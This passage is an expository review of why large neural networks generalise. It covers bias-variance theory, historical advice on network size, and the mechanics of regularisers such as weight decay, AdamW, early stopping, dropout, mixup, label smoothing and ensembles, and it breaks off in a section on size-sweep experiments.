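# Large Neural Networks and Countermeasures Against Overfitting: The Approach and Whether It Explains Generalisation

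## The large-model approach and the two claims made for it

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that fits neural networks with many layers to data. Practitioners usually approach a hard problem with a network large enough to memorise every training example, then take separate steps to help it predict well on new ones. For decades, by contrast, the standard statistical advice was to use a model no bigger than the data could support.

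A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, most of which are weights on the connections between units. It turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output, such as a label. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that reduce the loss, a measure of average error on the training data. Practitioners keep two other sets of examples, the validation data and the test data, out of training. They use the validation data to choose settings, such as the size of the network or when to stop training, and the average prediction error on it is the validation loss. They don't use the test data until the end, because choosing the settings with the lowest validation loss makes that loss slightly too low as an estimate of the error on new data.

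Generalisation means performing well on new data drawn from the same source as the training data. A model overfits when it fits features of the training data that do not hold more widely, which raises its error on new data. It underfits when it is too simple to capture the pattern, so its error is high even on the training data. Capacity is the range of functions a network can represent. People often measure it by counting parameters, but this is crude because the size of the weights also matters. A network is overparameterised if it has enough parameters to fit every training example exactly, even when the labels are random. Interpolation means fitting every training example exactly, including the noise.

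### Bias and variance

Why should a model that fits its training data better ever predict worse? Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, answered with a piece of algebra from statistics. Write D for a training set, f(x; D) for the prediction at input x of a model trained on D, and E[y | x] for the average true response at x, which is the best possible prediction under squared error. Now imagine collecting many training sets of the same size and training a fresh model on each. The average squared error at x splits in two:

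$$E_D\big[(f(x;D)-E[y|x])^2\big] = \big(E_D[f(x;D)]-E[y|x]\big)^2 + E_D\big[(f(x;D)-E_D[f(x;D)])^2\big]$$

The first term on the right is the squared bias, the error of the average prediction. The second is the variance, the scatter of the individual models around their own average. To derive the formula, add and subtract the average prediction inside the square on the left and expand; the cross term averages to zero. (Error in predicting y itself has a third part, the noise in y, which no model can remove.)

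Suppose several analysts try to recover a smooth curve from 100 measurements, each with random noise of standard deviation 0.2. One connects the points. At the measured points this method has no bias, because the noise averages out over many repetitions, but each fit includes all the noise, so the variance there is 0.2², or 0.04. Another ignores the data and draws the same curve every time. This has zero variance but a large bias, unless the guess was lucky. A sensible analyst smooths the data somewhat, which adds a little bias at the sharp bends but greatly reduces the variance. The analyst can choose how much to smooth by cross-validation, which means holding out some points, fitting the rest and checking how well the fit predicts the held-out points.

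### Matching the model to the data

The older advice was to choose a model of intermediate size, larger when there is more data, on the reasoning that small models have high bias and large ones high variance. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis generalised this in a 1974 book as structural risk minimisation. The analyst ranks the candidate models by capacity and chooses the one with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty for capacity. Their measure of capacity, the VC dimension, is the size of the largest set of points that the models in a class can split into two groups in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, it is three.

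Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, used this theory to give advice on sizing networks. They studied networks of simple on-off units with W weights and N units, and asked how many training examples would justify trusting the network on all but a fraction ε of future cases. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the answer was W/ε. For 90% accuracy, that means about ten examples per weight, which matched a rule of thumb that the engineer Bernard Widrow had already proposed from experience. But the guarantee they proved requires (32W/ε) ln(32N/ε) training examples, of which the network must classify at least a fraction 1 − ε/2 correctly. For 90% accuracy, a network with 1,000 weights and 50 units would need about 3.1 million examples by that formula and 10,000 by the rule of thumb. Baum and Haussler called the constant 32 an overestimate. Their matching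 lower bound is also a worst case. It shows that too few examples will fail for some distributions of data, which may not arise in practice.

But the same paper has a less familiar result that allows for large networks, provided something in the training keeps most of their weights out of use. If the engineer starts with a large network and uses a training method that sets as many weights as possible to zero, the number of examples needed depends mainly on how many weights are still in use, and grows only with the logarithm of the network's original size.

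Practitioners' advice was moving the same way by the end of the 1990s. Sarle (1997), in *Neural Network FAQ, part 3 of 7*, a guide posted monthly to an internet discussion group, reported that serious overfitting is unlikely with 30 training cases per weight, and that five may be enough for noise-free data. But he thought such ratios crude at best and held that they do not apply to networks trained with regularisation, meaning techniques that restrain a model without removing parts of it. He called a large number of hidden units (the units between input and output) essential with early stopping, which ends training before the network has fully fitted its data. He was more cautious about weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each training step, and advised keeping the number of weights below half the number of training cases.

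### A pessimistic verdict in 1992

Geman and colleagues drew a much more pessimistic conclusion from the bias-variance formula and supported it with experiments. In one, networks learned to distinguish points above a wavy line from points below it, using 100 training examples. They repeated the training on 100 independent training sets to measure bias and variance separately. When the line alone determined each label, the largest network tried, with 15 hidden units, did best. When they added noise to the labels near the line, a network with a single hidden unit did best, because variance adds more to the error when labels are noisy.

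Their second task used 1,200 handwritten digits from 12 people, as images of 16 by 16 pixels, with each pixel flipped at random with probability 0.2. They trained each network on 200 digits. As they added hidden units, bias fell and variance rose, broadly as expected, except that variance dipped again for the largest networks. They attributed the dip to incomplete training, because they had stopped training each network when it performed best. They also ran the largest size, 24 hidden units, only 10 times, compared with 50 for the others, so the dip is weak evidence of anything. Still, all these networks were far too large by the sizing rules of the day. With 256 input pixels and ten outputs, a network with four hidden units has 1,078 weights, and one with 24 has 6,418. Under Widrow's rule, the largest network would have needed about 64,000 training digits.

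Geman and colleagues based their pessimism on an extrapolation to harder problems. Given unlimited data, a general-purpose network can approach the best possible performance on any task. But they argued that for a task like reading any legible character in any style and lighting, a large enough training set "exists only in theory". The examples will never cover the space of possible images, so the network must extrapolate, and nothing in a general-purpose design makes it extrapolate correctly. Their remedy was to build the right bias in by hand. They illustrated this with a method that classifies a digit by its nearest stored examples. It clearly beat the neural network once they measured nearness by how far one digit must bend to match another, instead of by counting differing pixels. They concluded that general-purpose networks were "largely inadequate for difficult problems in machine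 perception and machine learning".

That forecast failed. Windows on Theory's *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, a blog essay, calls it completely wrong in hindsight, and notes that transformers, the design behind current language models, have if anything less built-in structure than the image networks of 1992. It argues that a large enough change of scale makes deep learning a different kind of process from fitting a statistical model. That may be so, but a more ordinary explanation is possible. The formula is an identity and remains true, but the forecast also relied on two assumptions outside it, one about how much data people would one day collect and one that variance must keep rising with network size. Geman and colleagues drew both from the experience of their time. Later work on double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls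 again as a network grows, undermined the second.

### The case for a large model

One argument against limiting size came from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights that expresses beliefs held before seeing the data. The data then shift probability towards the weight settings that fit, and the prediction is an average over all settings, in proportion to their updated probability. In his University of Toronto doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, Neal (1994) worked out priors that stay sensible as the number of hidden units goes to infinity. These priors scale down each unit's contribution as units are added. If each of H units adds an independent random term with variance s²/H, the sum has variance s² whatever H is, so the network's output varies no more under the prior with a million units than with a hundred.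 In the limit, some of these priors become Gaussian processes, a standard statistical tool for describing random functions, whether smooth or jagged.

If that is right, there is no reason to shrink the network when data are scarce. *Computing with infinite networks*, a 1996 paper, contrasts two views of network size. Anyone who simply looks for the best-fitting weights expects an infinite network to overfit. A Bayesian sees little sense in choosing the network's size by the size of the dataset, because the model should reflect what one believes about the problem, and the problem is the same however many examples there are. Neal also tested the idea and got good results on small datasets with large networks. However, he averaged over many weight settings, while most deep learning since has used a single setting found by gradient descent, so his argument does not automatically carry over.

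By 2016, using a large model was textbook advice. In the chapter *Regularization for Deep Learning* of their textbook, Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville define regularisation as any change to a learning algorithm meant to reduce its error on new data but not its training error. They accept the bias-variance account, and describe a good regulariser as one that greatly reduces variance while only slightly increasing bias. But they disagree with the older advice about model size. They argue that the process that produces photographs or sentences is so complicated that it almost certainly lies outside any family of models one could write down, so there is no "right" number of parameters to look for. They report that in practice the best model is almost always a large one with suitable regularisation. They base this on practitioners' experience and give no experiment to support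 it. The usual example is AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the deep-learning boom.

Andrew Ng, whose online courses have introduced many engineers to the subject, teaches the same thing as a procedure. The engineer first checks the error on the training data and, if it is too high, makes the network bigger. Once that error is low, the engineer checks the error on held-out data and, if it is too high, gets more data and repeats the process. Ng tells students who worry that a network might be too big that a larger network with well-chosen regularisation usually does at least as well as a smaller one. He does concede that bigger networks need more computation, which makes them slower to train and run.

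### A polynomial with fifteen terms too many

The reasoning is easier to follow in a model with a handful of parameters. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, fits curves of the form f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … to data from three functions of varying complexity. He compares a 2nd-order polynomial, a plain 15th-order polynomial, and a 15th-order polynomial trained on a different loss:

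$$L(w) = -\log p(y \mid f(x,w)) + \sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1$$

The first part measures how badly the curve fits the data. Under the usual assumptions about noise, it is the squared error multiplied by a scaling factor. The second part is a penalty that grows with the order of the term. With γ = 2, for instance, a coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the penalty if it is on x and 32,768 if it is on x¹⁵.

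The 2nd-order curve is steady on small samples, but if the true function has more bends than a parabola, the curve cannot fit them however much data it has. The plain 15th-order curve has sixteen coefficients, so it can pass exactly through any sixteen points at different positions, but it may swing wildly between them. It becomes reliable only when data are plentiful. Averaged over 100 fits, the penalised curve did at least as well as both others on all three problems at every sample size.

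It does this because the first part of the loss is a sum over data points and the second part is not. Suppose, again with γ = 2, that a coefficient of 0.5 on x¹⁰ would improve the fit by one unit of loss per data point. The penalty for it is 2¹⁰ × 0.25 = 256. With 20 points, the total improvement is only 20, so the fitted curve stays close to a low-order one. With 1,000 points, the improvement is nearly four times the penalty. Nobody has to choose the order of the polynomial to suit the sample, because the balance between the two parts of the loss shifts as data accumulate.

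A 2nd-order polynomial rules out every curve with a cubic term, whereas the penalised polynomial rules out no curves but favours some over others. Wilson calls this kind of preference a soft inductive bias and builds a wider argument about deep learning on it. He also cites an example with real networks, a 2021 method called residual pathway priors. Networks with a mild preference for treating rotated molecules alike did about as well as networks forced to do so, and much better where a symmetry held only approximately. On this view, Geman and colleagues were right that learning from limited data needs a bias, but wrong to think it had to be hard-wired.

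The penalty has to suit the problem, however. Wilson discusses a textbook example by Christopher Bishop in which a Bayesian criterion picks a polynomial of middling order, apparently confirming the older advice. He traces the result to a prior that treats all coefficients alike, as ordinary weight decay does, and under that prior extra terms do hurt. His own penalty works because low-order terms carry most of the signal in his problems, and it would be a poor choice for small samples from a function that was mostly x¹⁵. In a network with millions of weights, it is much harder to know which penalty would meet the condition "regularise appropriately".

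### Two claims

In the polynomial example, the large model predicts best because of the penalty, since the plain 15th-order fit fails on small samples. For neural networks, there are two separate claims. The practical claim is that a large network with well-chosen countermeasures predicts at least as well as a smaller one, where a countermeasure is any step against overfitting other than making the network smaller. The explanatory claim is that the countermeasures are why large networks generalise. The practical claim could be true even if the explanatory claim is false. Training by gradient descent might by itself lead to well-behaved solutions among the many that fit the data, an effect known as implicit regularisation, and countermeasures such as weight decay might add only a little. An engineer choosing a network size needs only the practical claim, but predicting when large networks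 will fail also requires knowing whether the explanatory claim is true.

Experiments can test both claims by changing the size of the network or removing a countermeasure while everything else stays fixed, but their results hold only for the data and sizes tested. A defender can also use the words "well-chosen" to blame any failure of a large network on poor choices, so a fair test tunes the small and large networks equally hard. Theorists can prove that a mechanism is enough to make an overparameterised model generalise under stated assumptions, but whether that mechanism operates in a particular trained network is a separate question. Training records of widely used models show what large networks with countermeasures achieved at full scale, which is relevant to the practical claim. They are weak evidence for the explanatory claim because the builders usually changed the size, the data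 and the countermeasures together.

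## How each countermeasure against overfitting works

A countermeasure can change the objective (the quantity that training minimises), the data, the path that training takes through the possible weights, or the final predictor. Each one also relies on an assumption about the problem, and it does harm if that assumption is wrong or the countermeasure is too strong.

Engineers judge how strong a countermeasure should be by plotting the loss on the training data and the loss on the validation data as training proceeds. When a network overfits, the training loss keeps falling while the validation loss starts to rise. When a countermeasure is too strong, both losses usually level off early at a high value. In classification, the validation loss can rise while validation accuracy is still improving, which Shekhovtsov's *Regularizers*, a set of lecture slides from the Czech Technical University,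 lists among the symptoms of overfitting. Accuracy depends only on which label gets the highest probability, but the usual loss is −ln of the probability given to the correct label. The loss for a misclassified example is 2.3 if the network gave the correct label a probability of 0.1, and 6.9 if it gave 0.001. A network that makes fewer mistakes, but makes them with more confidence, can therefore have a higher loss.

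### Penalties on the size of the weights

The L2 penalty changes the objective. If J(w) is the ordinary loss, training minimises J(w) + (a/2)‖w‖² instead, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and a sets the strength. The gradient of the penalty is aw, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η (the step size) becomes

$$w \leftarrow (1-\eta a)\,w - \eta\nabla J(w)$$

Each step shrinks every weight by a constant factor and then applies the usual gradient update, which is why people also call the method weight decay. With η = 0.1 and a = 0.01, the factor is 0.999, so a weight that has no effect on the loss halves about every 700 steps.

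A weight that does affect the loss settles where the two forces balance. Near its minimum, the loss is roughly a quadratic bowl, and for linear regression it is exactly one. The bowl is steep in some directions and shallow in others. The steepness along each of its main directions is an eigenvalue s of the matrix of second derivatives. If the unpenalised minimum lies at w* along one of these directions, the penalised solution minimises (s/2)(w − w*)² + (a/2)w². Setting the derivative to zero gives s(w − w*) + aw = 0, so

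$$w = \frac{s}{s+a}\,w^*$$

In a direction with eigenvalue s, a penalty of strength a keeps the fraction s/(s + a) of the original solution. If a = 1 and five directions have eigenvalues 100, 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the fractions are 0.990, 0.909, 0.500, 0.091 and 0.010, which sum to 2.5. Statisticians call this sum the effective number of parameters, and it is often a better guide to capacity than the raw count, which here is five.

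Shrinking the shallow directions helps because noise affects the estimates most there. In linear regression with noise variance σ², the unpenalised estimate along a direction has variance σ²/s, which is 100σ² for the shallowest of the five. The penalty cuts that to about 0.01σ². It also biases the estimate, which is now close to zero whatever the true value, but the estimate is still more accurate on average unless the true value is more than about ten times σ. Along the steepest direction the penalty changes almost nothing. If the loss is a sum over examples, the eigenvalues also grow with the amount of data, so a fixed penalty has less effect, as in Wilson's polynomial example.

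Weight decay assumes that the solution needs large weights only where the data clearly support them. In Bayesian terms, this is a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. With a = 100, the effective number of parameters in the example falls to 0.6 and even the weight component along the steepest direction is halved, so both loss curves stay high. *Regularization for Deep Learning* warns that too much decay in a neural network can also trap training at a poor solution, where some units' weights are so small that the units contribute almost nothing.

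A variant, the L1 penalty, adds the sum of the weights' absolute values, multiplied by a. Its pull towards zero doesn't weaken as a weight shrinks, so it can set a weight to exactly 0. With s = 1 and a = 1, it turns a weight of 3 into 2 and a weight of 0.8 into 0, where the L2 penalty would give 1.5 and 0.4. Baum and Haussler's result for large networks depends on some weights being unused, and the L1 penalty is one way to achieve that.

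### Why weight decay differs from the L2 penalty under Adam

For plain gradient descent, the L2 penalty and weight decay are equivalent. They differ under Adam, a widely used training algorithm that gives each weight its own step size. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient, m̂, and of its squared gradient, v̂, and moves the weight in proportion to m̂/√v̂. When the loss includes an L2 penalty, Adam divides the penalty's gradient by √v̂ too, so weights with large gradients decay less.

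Suppose two weights both equal 1, the penalty strength is 0.01, and the typical gradients are 1 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second. The penalty shrinks the first by about 0.01η per step and the second by about 0.1η, a tenfold difference that nothing in the problem justifies.

Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, moved the decay outside the division. In the form now common, with λ for the decay coefficient and δ for a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their algorithm, AdamW, makes the update

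$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\delta} - \eta\lambda w_t$$

Now both weights shrink by the same fraction. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that when an algorithm scales each weight's gradient differently, no single L2 strength can reproduce this uniform decay. On image-recognition tasks, AdamW had about 15% lower test error, in relative terms, than Adam with an L2 penalty. AdamW has since become standard for language models, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as the typical value of λ.

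It is less clear why uniform decay should work better. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) proposes that AdamW makes the weight vectors of different units turn at similar rates, whereas with an L2 penalty the rate depends on the size of each unit's gradients, so some parts of the network learn faster than others.

### Early stopping

Early stopping cuts training short. The engineer measures the validation loss at regular intervals and saves a copy of the weights whenever the loss reaches a new low. When the loss has not improved for a set period, the engineer stops training and goes back to the last saved copy.

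In the quadratic bowl this does much the same as an L2 penalty. Start at w = 0. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining distance to w* by (1 − ηs), so after t steps the distance is (1 − ηs)ᵗ times what it was, and

$$w_t = \big(1-(1-\eta s)^t\big)\,w^*$$

The table compares this fraction with the one from the L2 penalty for the same five directions. The learning rate is 0.01.

| Eigenvalue s | L2 penalty, a = 1 | Stopped at 100 steps | Stopped at 1,000 steps |
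|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.634 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.095 | 0.632 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.095 |
| Effective parameters | 2.50 | 2.74 | 3.73 |

Training fits the steep directions first and the shallow ones much later. Early stopping closely matches the penalty when ηt = 1/a (here, 100 steps), though its cut-off is sharper. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) proved a bound for linear regression in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*. In the limit of very small steps, and with training time matched to the penalty in this way, the expected error of the stopped solution is at most 1.69 times that of the penalised one. Their proof makes no assumption about the inputs. The correspondence is only a guide for deep networks, because their loss is not a fixed bowl.

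Early stopping assumes that gradient descent learns the real pattern before the noise, and that a good solution lies fairly close to the starting weights. It is convenient because one training run is enough to compare every stopping time, whereas each new penalty strength needs its own run. Training can easily stop too soon when the validation loss fluctuates and the waiting period is short. Both loss curves are then still falling at the end.

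Early stopping also requires validation examples that can't be used for training. The engineer can then retrain from scratch on all the data, using the training length found in the first run, but it is unclear whether to match the number of steps or the number of epochs (full passes over the data). The engineer can instead continue training from the saved weights with the validation data added, until the loss on those examples falls to the training loss at which the first run stopped. *Regularization for Deep Learning* points out that this may never happen.

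### Dropout

Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, introduced it, and Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, gave the full account. For every training example, each unit stays in the network with probability p and otherwise outputs zero. If y_j is the output of unit j and w_ij the weight from it to unit i in the next layer, the input to unit i is

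$$z_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, r_j\, y_j + b_i, \qquad r_j = 1 \text{ with probability } p, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

where b_i is a constant that training also adjusts. The gradient step then changes only the weights that took part. At test time every unit is present, and the engineer multiplies the weights by p to compensate. With p = 0.5, a unit with output 2 and weight 3 contributes 6 half the time during training and nothing the other half. At test time, the halved weight contributes 3 every time, which is the same on average. (Most current software divides the surviving outputs by p during training instead, so that nothing needs to change at test time.)

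A network with n units that can drop out contains 2ⁿ smaller networks that share weights, and the network used at test time approximates their average. Hinton and colleagues note that for a classifier with one hidden layer, halving the weights gives exactly the geometric mean of the smaller networks' predictions, rescaled so the probabilities sum to one. For deeper networks the result is only approximate, but the approximation appears to be good. On MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, Srivastava and colleagues had to average about 50 randomly sampled networks to match the single network with scaled weights, and sampling more gave no clear gain.

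In linear regression, dropping inputs is equivalent to adding an L2 penalty. The random prediction Σ r_j w_j x_j has mean pΣ w_j x_j and variance p(1 − p)Σ w_j² x_j². The expected squared error is the squared error of the mean prediction plus this variance, which penalises squared weights more heavily for inputs with large values. For the scaled weights used at test time, the penalty's strength is (1 − p)/p, which is 1 at p = 0.5 and 0.25 at p = 0.8. No such exact equivalence holds for deep networks.

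Srivastava and colleagues attribute dropout's benefit in deep networks to reduced co-adaptation, in which a unit becomes useful only in combination with particular other units whose mistakes it corrects. These combinations may fit the training data well but fail on new data. Because dropout removes units at random during training, a unit cannot depend on any particular other unit and has to be useful in many contexts. This explanation assumes that the problem has many partly redundant clues. For example, a face can be recognised from the mouth when the nose is hidden.

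*Regularization for Deep Learning* describes a control experiment that helps to test whether dropout works through noise alone. David Warde-Farley and colleagues applied the same random masks as dropout but trained all the sub-networks jointly, to do well as a group instead of individually. The regularising effect almost disappeared, which suggests that it depends on training each sub-network to predict well without the others.

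Srivastava and colleagues also compared dropout with other methods on one MNIST network, choosing the strength of each on validation data. The test error was 1.62% with an L2 penalty, 1.25% with dropout and an L2 penalty, and 1.05% with dropout and a cap on the length of each unit's vector of incoming weights. In another experiment, with three hidden layers of 2,048 units, the test error barely changed for p between 0.4 and 0.8. At p = 0.1 it rose to 2.7%, and the training error was also high, showing that the network was underfitting. When the layers were widened to keep the average number of surviving units the same, the test error fell to 1.7%.

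When a network is trained with dropout, software usually records the training loss with some units missing and the validation loss with all of them present. A training loss above the validation loss therefore doesn't by itself indicate a problem.

Dropout is now used less in training where networks see each example only once. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, trained language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters for a single epoch. Those trained without dropout had a lower loss on held-out text and did better on tests of grammar and question answering. Because the text is new at every step, there is little to memorise, so dropout's noise hinders training and brings little benefit.

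### Data augmentation and mixing examples

Augmentation expands the training data with altered copies of the examples, such as photographs shifted by a few pixels, slightly rotated or enlarged, which keep their original labels. The method explicitly assumes that these changes do not affect the correct answer. It is easy to choose a change that breaks this assumption, since mirroring turns a "b" into a "d" and half a turn makes a 6 into a 9.

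Statisticians describe data augmentation as replacing one estimate of the data's distribution with another. Ordinary training minimises the average loss at the n training points, so the objective places no direct constraint on predictions anywhere else. Vicinal risk minimisation replaces each point with a narrow distribution around it and minimises the average loss over these distributions. *On the benefits of defining vicinal distributions in latent space* (2020) gives random noise added to the inputs as one example. In linear regression, noise of variance τ² on every input raises the expected squared error of each example by τ²‖w‖², so adding this noise is also an L2 penalty. Shifting or rotating images is more specific, because it uses knowledge about images that no general penalty on weights contains.

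Mixup, which *mixup* (2017) introduced, blends pairs of examples, including their labels:

$$\tilde x = m\,x_i + (1-m)\,x_j, \qquad \tilde y = m\,y_i + (1-m)\,y_j$$

Mixup trains the network on blends of two examples and their labels, so a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog". The mixing weight m is drawn at random from a Beta(α, α) distribution. When α = 1, every value of m between 0 and 1 is equally likely. As α approaches 0, m is nearly always close to 0 or 1, and the method becomes ordinary training. Mixup encourages predictions to change in a straight line between training examples. This is a simple way to fill the gap between them, though not a realistic one, since an even blend of two photographs is not a photograph of anything. It also discourages the abrupt changes in prediction that memorising individual examples would need.

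With too much augmentation, the network uses its capacity on distorted examples that never occur in practice, and its loss on unaltered images rises in both the training and validation sets. Engineers can check for this by measuring the loss on the unaltered training images. The recorded training loss can be misleading because it is normally high with mixup, where even a perfect prediction for the cat-and-dog blend has a loss of 0.61.

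### Label smoothing

Label smoothing changes the targets in the objective. For a problem with k classes, it replaces the target of 1 for the correct class with 1 − ε(k − 1)/k, and the target of 0 for every other class with ε/k. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01.

A classifier's output layer is usually a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. These probabilities never reach exactly 1, so with ordinary labels a network can always lower its training loss by making its scores more extreme, and its weights grow without limit. With smoothed labels, the loss is lowest when the score for the correct class is a finite distance above the rest, here ln(0.91/0.01) ≈ 4.5, and it rises if the gap grows larger.

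Label smoothing assumes that some labels are wrong, and that a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. This is crude, because real errors tend to be between similar classes, such as two breeds of dog. If ε is too large, the network may still choose the right classes but assign them too little probability, in which case accuracy stays about the same while the validation loss, measured with ordinary labels, gets worse. As with mixup, the recorded training loss can't reach zero, and its lowest possible value in this example is 0.50.

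### Ensembles and distillation

An ensemble changes the final predictor. The engineer trains k networks separately and averages their predictions. Suppose each has errors with mean zero and variance v, and the errors of any two have covariance c. The expected squared error of the average is then

$$\frac{v}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,c$$

If the errors are independent, c is zero and five networks cut the error to a fifth. If all the networks make identical errors, c equals v and averaging does nothing. With v = 1 and c = 0.5, five networks bring the error down to 0.6, ten to 0.55, and no number can bring it below 0.5. (Later sections give the gains measured for language models.)

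Ensembling assumes that the networks make different mistakes. Different random starting weights and a different order of examples are often enough to ensure this. Bagging, an older technique, goes further and trains each model on a random resample of the data, which leaves out about a third of the examples. Averaging reduces variance but can't remove a bias that all the members share, so if each member underfits, the ensemble will too. Adding members does not normally cause overfitting, but there are too many once validation loss has stopped improving and each new member only adds to the computation needed for every prediction.

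Distillation trains a single network to imitate the ensemble, which reduces the computation needed to make predictions. The engineer runs the ensemble on a set of inputs, records its averaged probabilities q, and trains the new network, with probabilities p, to match them by minimising −Σ q_c ln p_c over the classes c. The inputs need no labels, so there can be far more of them than in the original training set. Often the engineer first divides the scores used to compute both sets of probabilities by a "temperature" above 1, which makes small probabilities larger and easier to learn from. If the ensemble gives a picture a probability of 0.8 for "husky", 0.19 for "wolf" and almost nothing for "lorry", the new network can learn that the picture looks more like a wolf than a lorry, which the label "husky" alone doesn't show.

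Distilling an ensemble into a single network works only if the ensemble's probabilities are informative and the single network is large enough to imitate them. The single network also copies the ensemble's mistakes. If training gives imitation too much weight relative to the true labels, the loss for matching the ensemble keeps falling while the validation loss on true labels stays level or rises.

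### The noise from small batches

Networks are usually trained with stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient of the full loss at each step from a small random batch of examples, so every step has a random error. The error averages zero, and its variance is roughly proportional to 1/B for a batch of B examples. Reducing the batch size from 512 to 32 therefore makes the variance about 16 times larger. The batch size affects the path of training even if the engineer chose it to suit the hardware.

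D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, write the update with weight decay as

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t - \eta\nabla L(w_t) + \eta g_t$$

where L is the full training loss and g_t is the random error. They conjecture that, averaged over time, this process behaves like training without noise on a loss with an extra penalty. The penalty is proportional to the learning rate, to the strength of the noise, and to how sharply the network's outputs change when its weights change. If so, small batches encode the assumption that solutions which survive small disturbances to the weights predict better.

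On this account, weight decay also sustains the noise by limiting the growth of the weights. Without it, a network that classifies all its training data correctly can keep increasing its weights until the loss, and with it the noise, falls almost to zero.

D'Angelo and colleagues tested this on image classifiers. Networks trained with the same decay but different initial learning rates ended with the same training loss and weight size, but their test errors differed, and a large initial learning rate gave the lowest error. So the final size of the weights can't be the whole reason decay helps in deep networks, despite what the linear example suggests. The test error was also lowest at an intermediate value of the product ηλ. This fits the conjecture but doesn't prove it, because their derivation relies on several approximations about the noise.

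With too much noise, the training loss levels off well above zero, then drops suddenly when the engineer lowers the learning rate. If the engineer never lowers the rate, the network stays underfitted.

### The order of work in practice

The usual order, which Andrew Ng teaches, is to get a network that can fit the training data and then deal with overfitting. *Lec3 Regularization*, a lecture from KAIST's Algorithmic Intelligence Laboratory, adds another reason to start large: overparameterised networks are usually easier to train. This order also makes faults easier to find. If a network can't fit its training data with every countermeasure off, it is too small, the training algorithm is badly configured, or the code has a bug, and no countermeasure will help.

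It makes sense to begin with countermeasures that need little computation or use knowledge of the problem. Early stopping adds almost no computation. Augmentation is a good choice when the engineer knows which changes to the input leave the answer the same. Weight decay requires setting only one number, while dropout may need a wider network. Srivastava and colleagues advise that if a layer works best with n units without dropout, it should have at least n/p units with dropout, where p is the probability of keeping a unit. Ensembles can wait until the end, since they multiply the computation needed for all the earlier steps.

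The last step is to tune the settings together on the validation data. Tuning them one at a time fails because several of them limit the same thing. In the linear example, suppose the best result comes from stopping at 100 steps, with 2.74 effective parameters. Adding a penalty of a = 1 and still stopping at 100 steps lowers that number to 2.40. Training longer can raise it to at most 2.5, so the engineer also has to weaken the penalty. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) proves that stopping early no longer helps in a linear regression once the L2 penalty is strong enough. An engineer may find early stopping essential when testing it without a penalty, but useless when the model already has a well-chosen one.

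Settings also interact through the training algorithm. With plain gradient descent, the shrinkage per step is ηa, so raising the learning rate η also strengthens the decay. When Loshchilov and Hutter tried many combinations of learning rate and L2 strength, the good ones lay along a diagonal. From some points on it, changing either setting alone made the results worse, but changing both could improve them. AdamW weakened this link but did not remove it. Its final weights are approximately a running average of past updates, and *Straight to Zero* (2025) gives the averaging window as about 1/(ηλ) steps. With a learning rate η of 0.001 and a decay λ of 0.1, that is 10,000 steps. Doubling the learning rate halves the window unless the engineer also halves the decay.

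Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, measured such shifts in the best weight decay across hundreds of language models. The best decay rose in proportion to the batch size, because larger batches mean fewer steps for the same amount of text, so a shorter window of steps covers the same share of it. For a model with 610 million parameters, the customary decay of 0.1 was right for batches of 252 text sequences. For batches of 8,064, the same settings gave a validation loss of 2.923. Retuning the learning rate made no difference, but retuning the decay lowered the loss to 2.891. Their formula also implies that training the same model on four times as much text halves the best decay, if the learning rate and batch size stay fixed. An earlier rule by Xi Wang and Laurence Aitchison, based on image models trained for many epochs, would have cut the decay to a quarter.

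Bergsma and colleagues trained their models on each piece of text only once, and D'Angelo and colleagues found that in such training weight decay acts by changing the effective step size, not by preventing overfitting. The results are good evidence that the settings depend on one another, but the formula may therefore not hold when a network is trained many times on the same small dataset. In that case, a practical approach is to vary the learning rate, weight decay and length of training together, and to search again after any large change to the network, batch size or data.

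## Experiments that vary network size on a fixed dataset

In a size sweep, researchers train networks of many sizes on the same data and compare their error on new data. This is the most direct test of the older advice to match a network's size to the data, and some early results did not fit that advice well. Martin and Pittman (1991) trained networks to read hand-printed letters and digits, and found that limiting capacity gave only marginal and inconsistent gains. Caruana, Lawrence and Giles investigated the reason in *Overfitting in Neural Nets* (2000).

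### Excess capacity with early stopping

One experiment used 21 noisy points from a sine curve. A polynomial of order 10 fitted them well, but one of order 20, which can pass through all 21 points, fitted the curve badly between them. The experiment then fitted networks with one hidden layer, using gradient descent with backpropagation, the standard way to compute the gradients. One hidden unit was too few, but 2, 10 and 50 all worked well, even though the network with 50 has 151 weights, about seven per data point. These networks were trained to completion, so early stopping can't explain the result.

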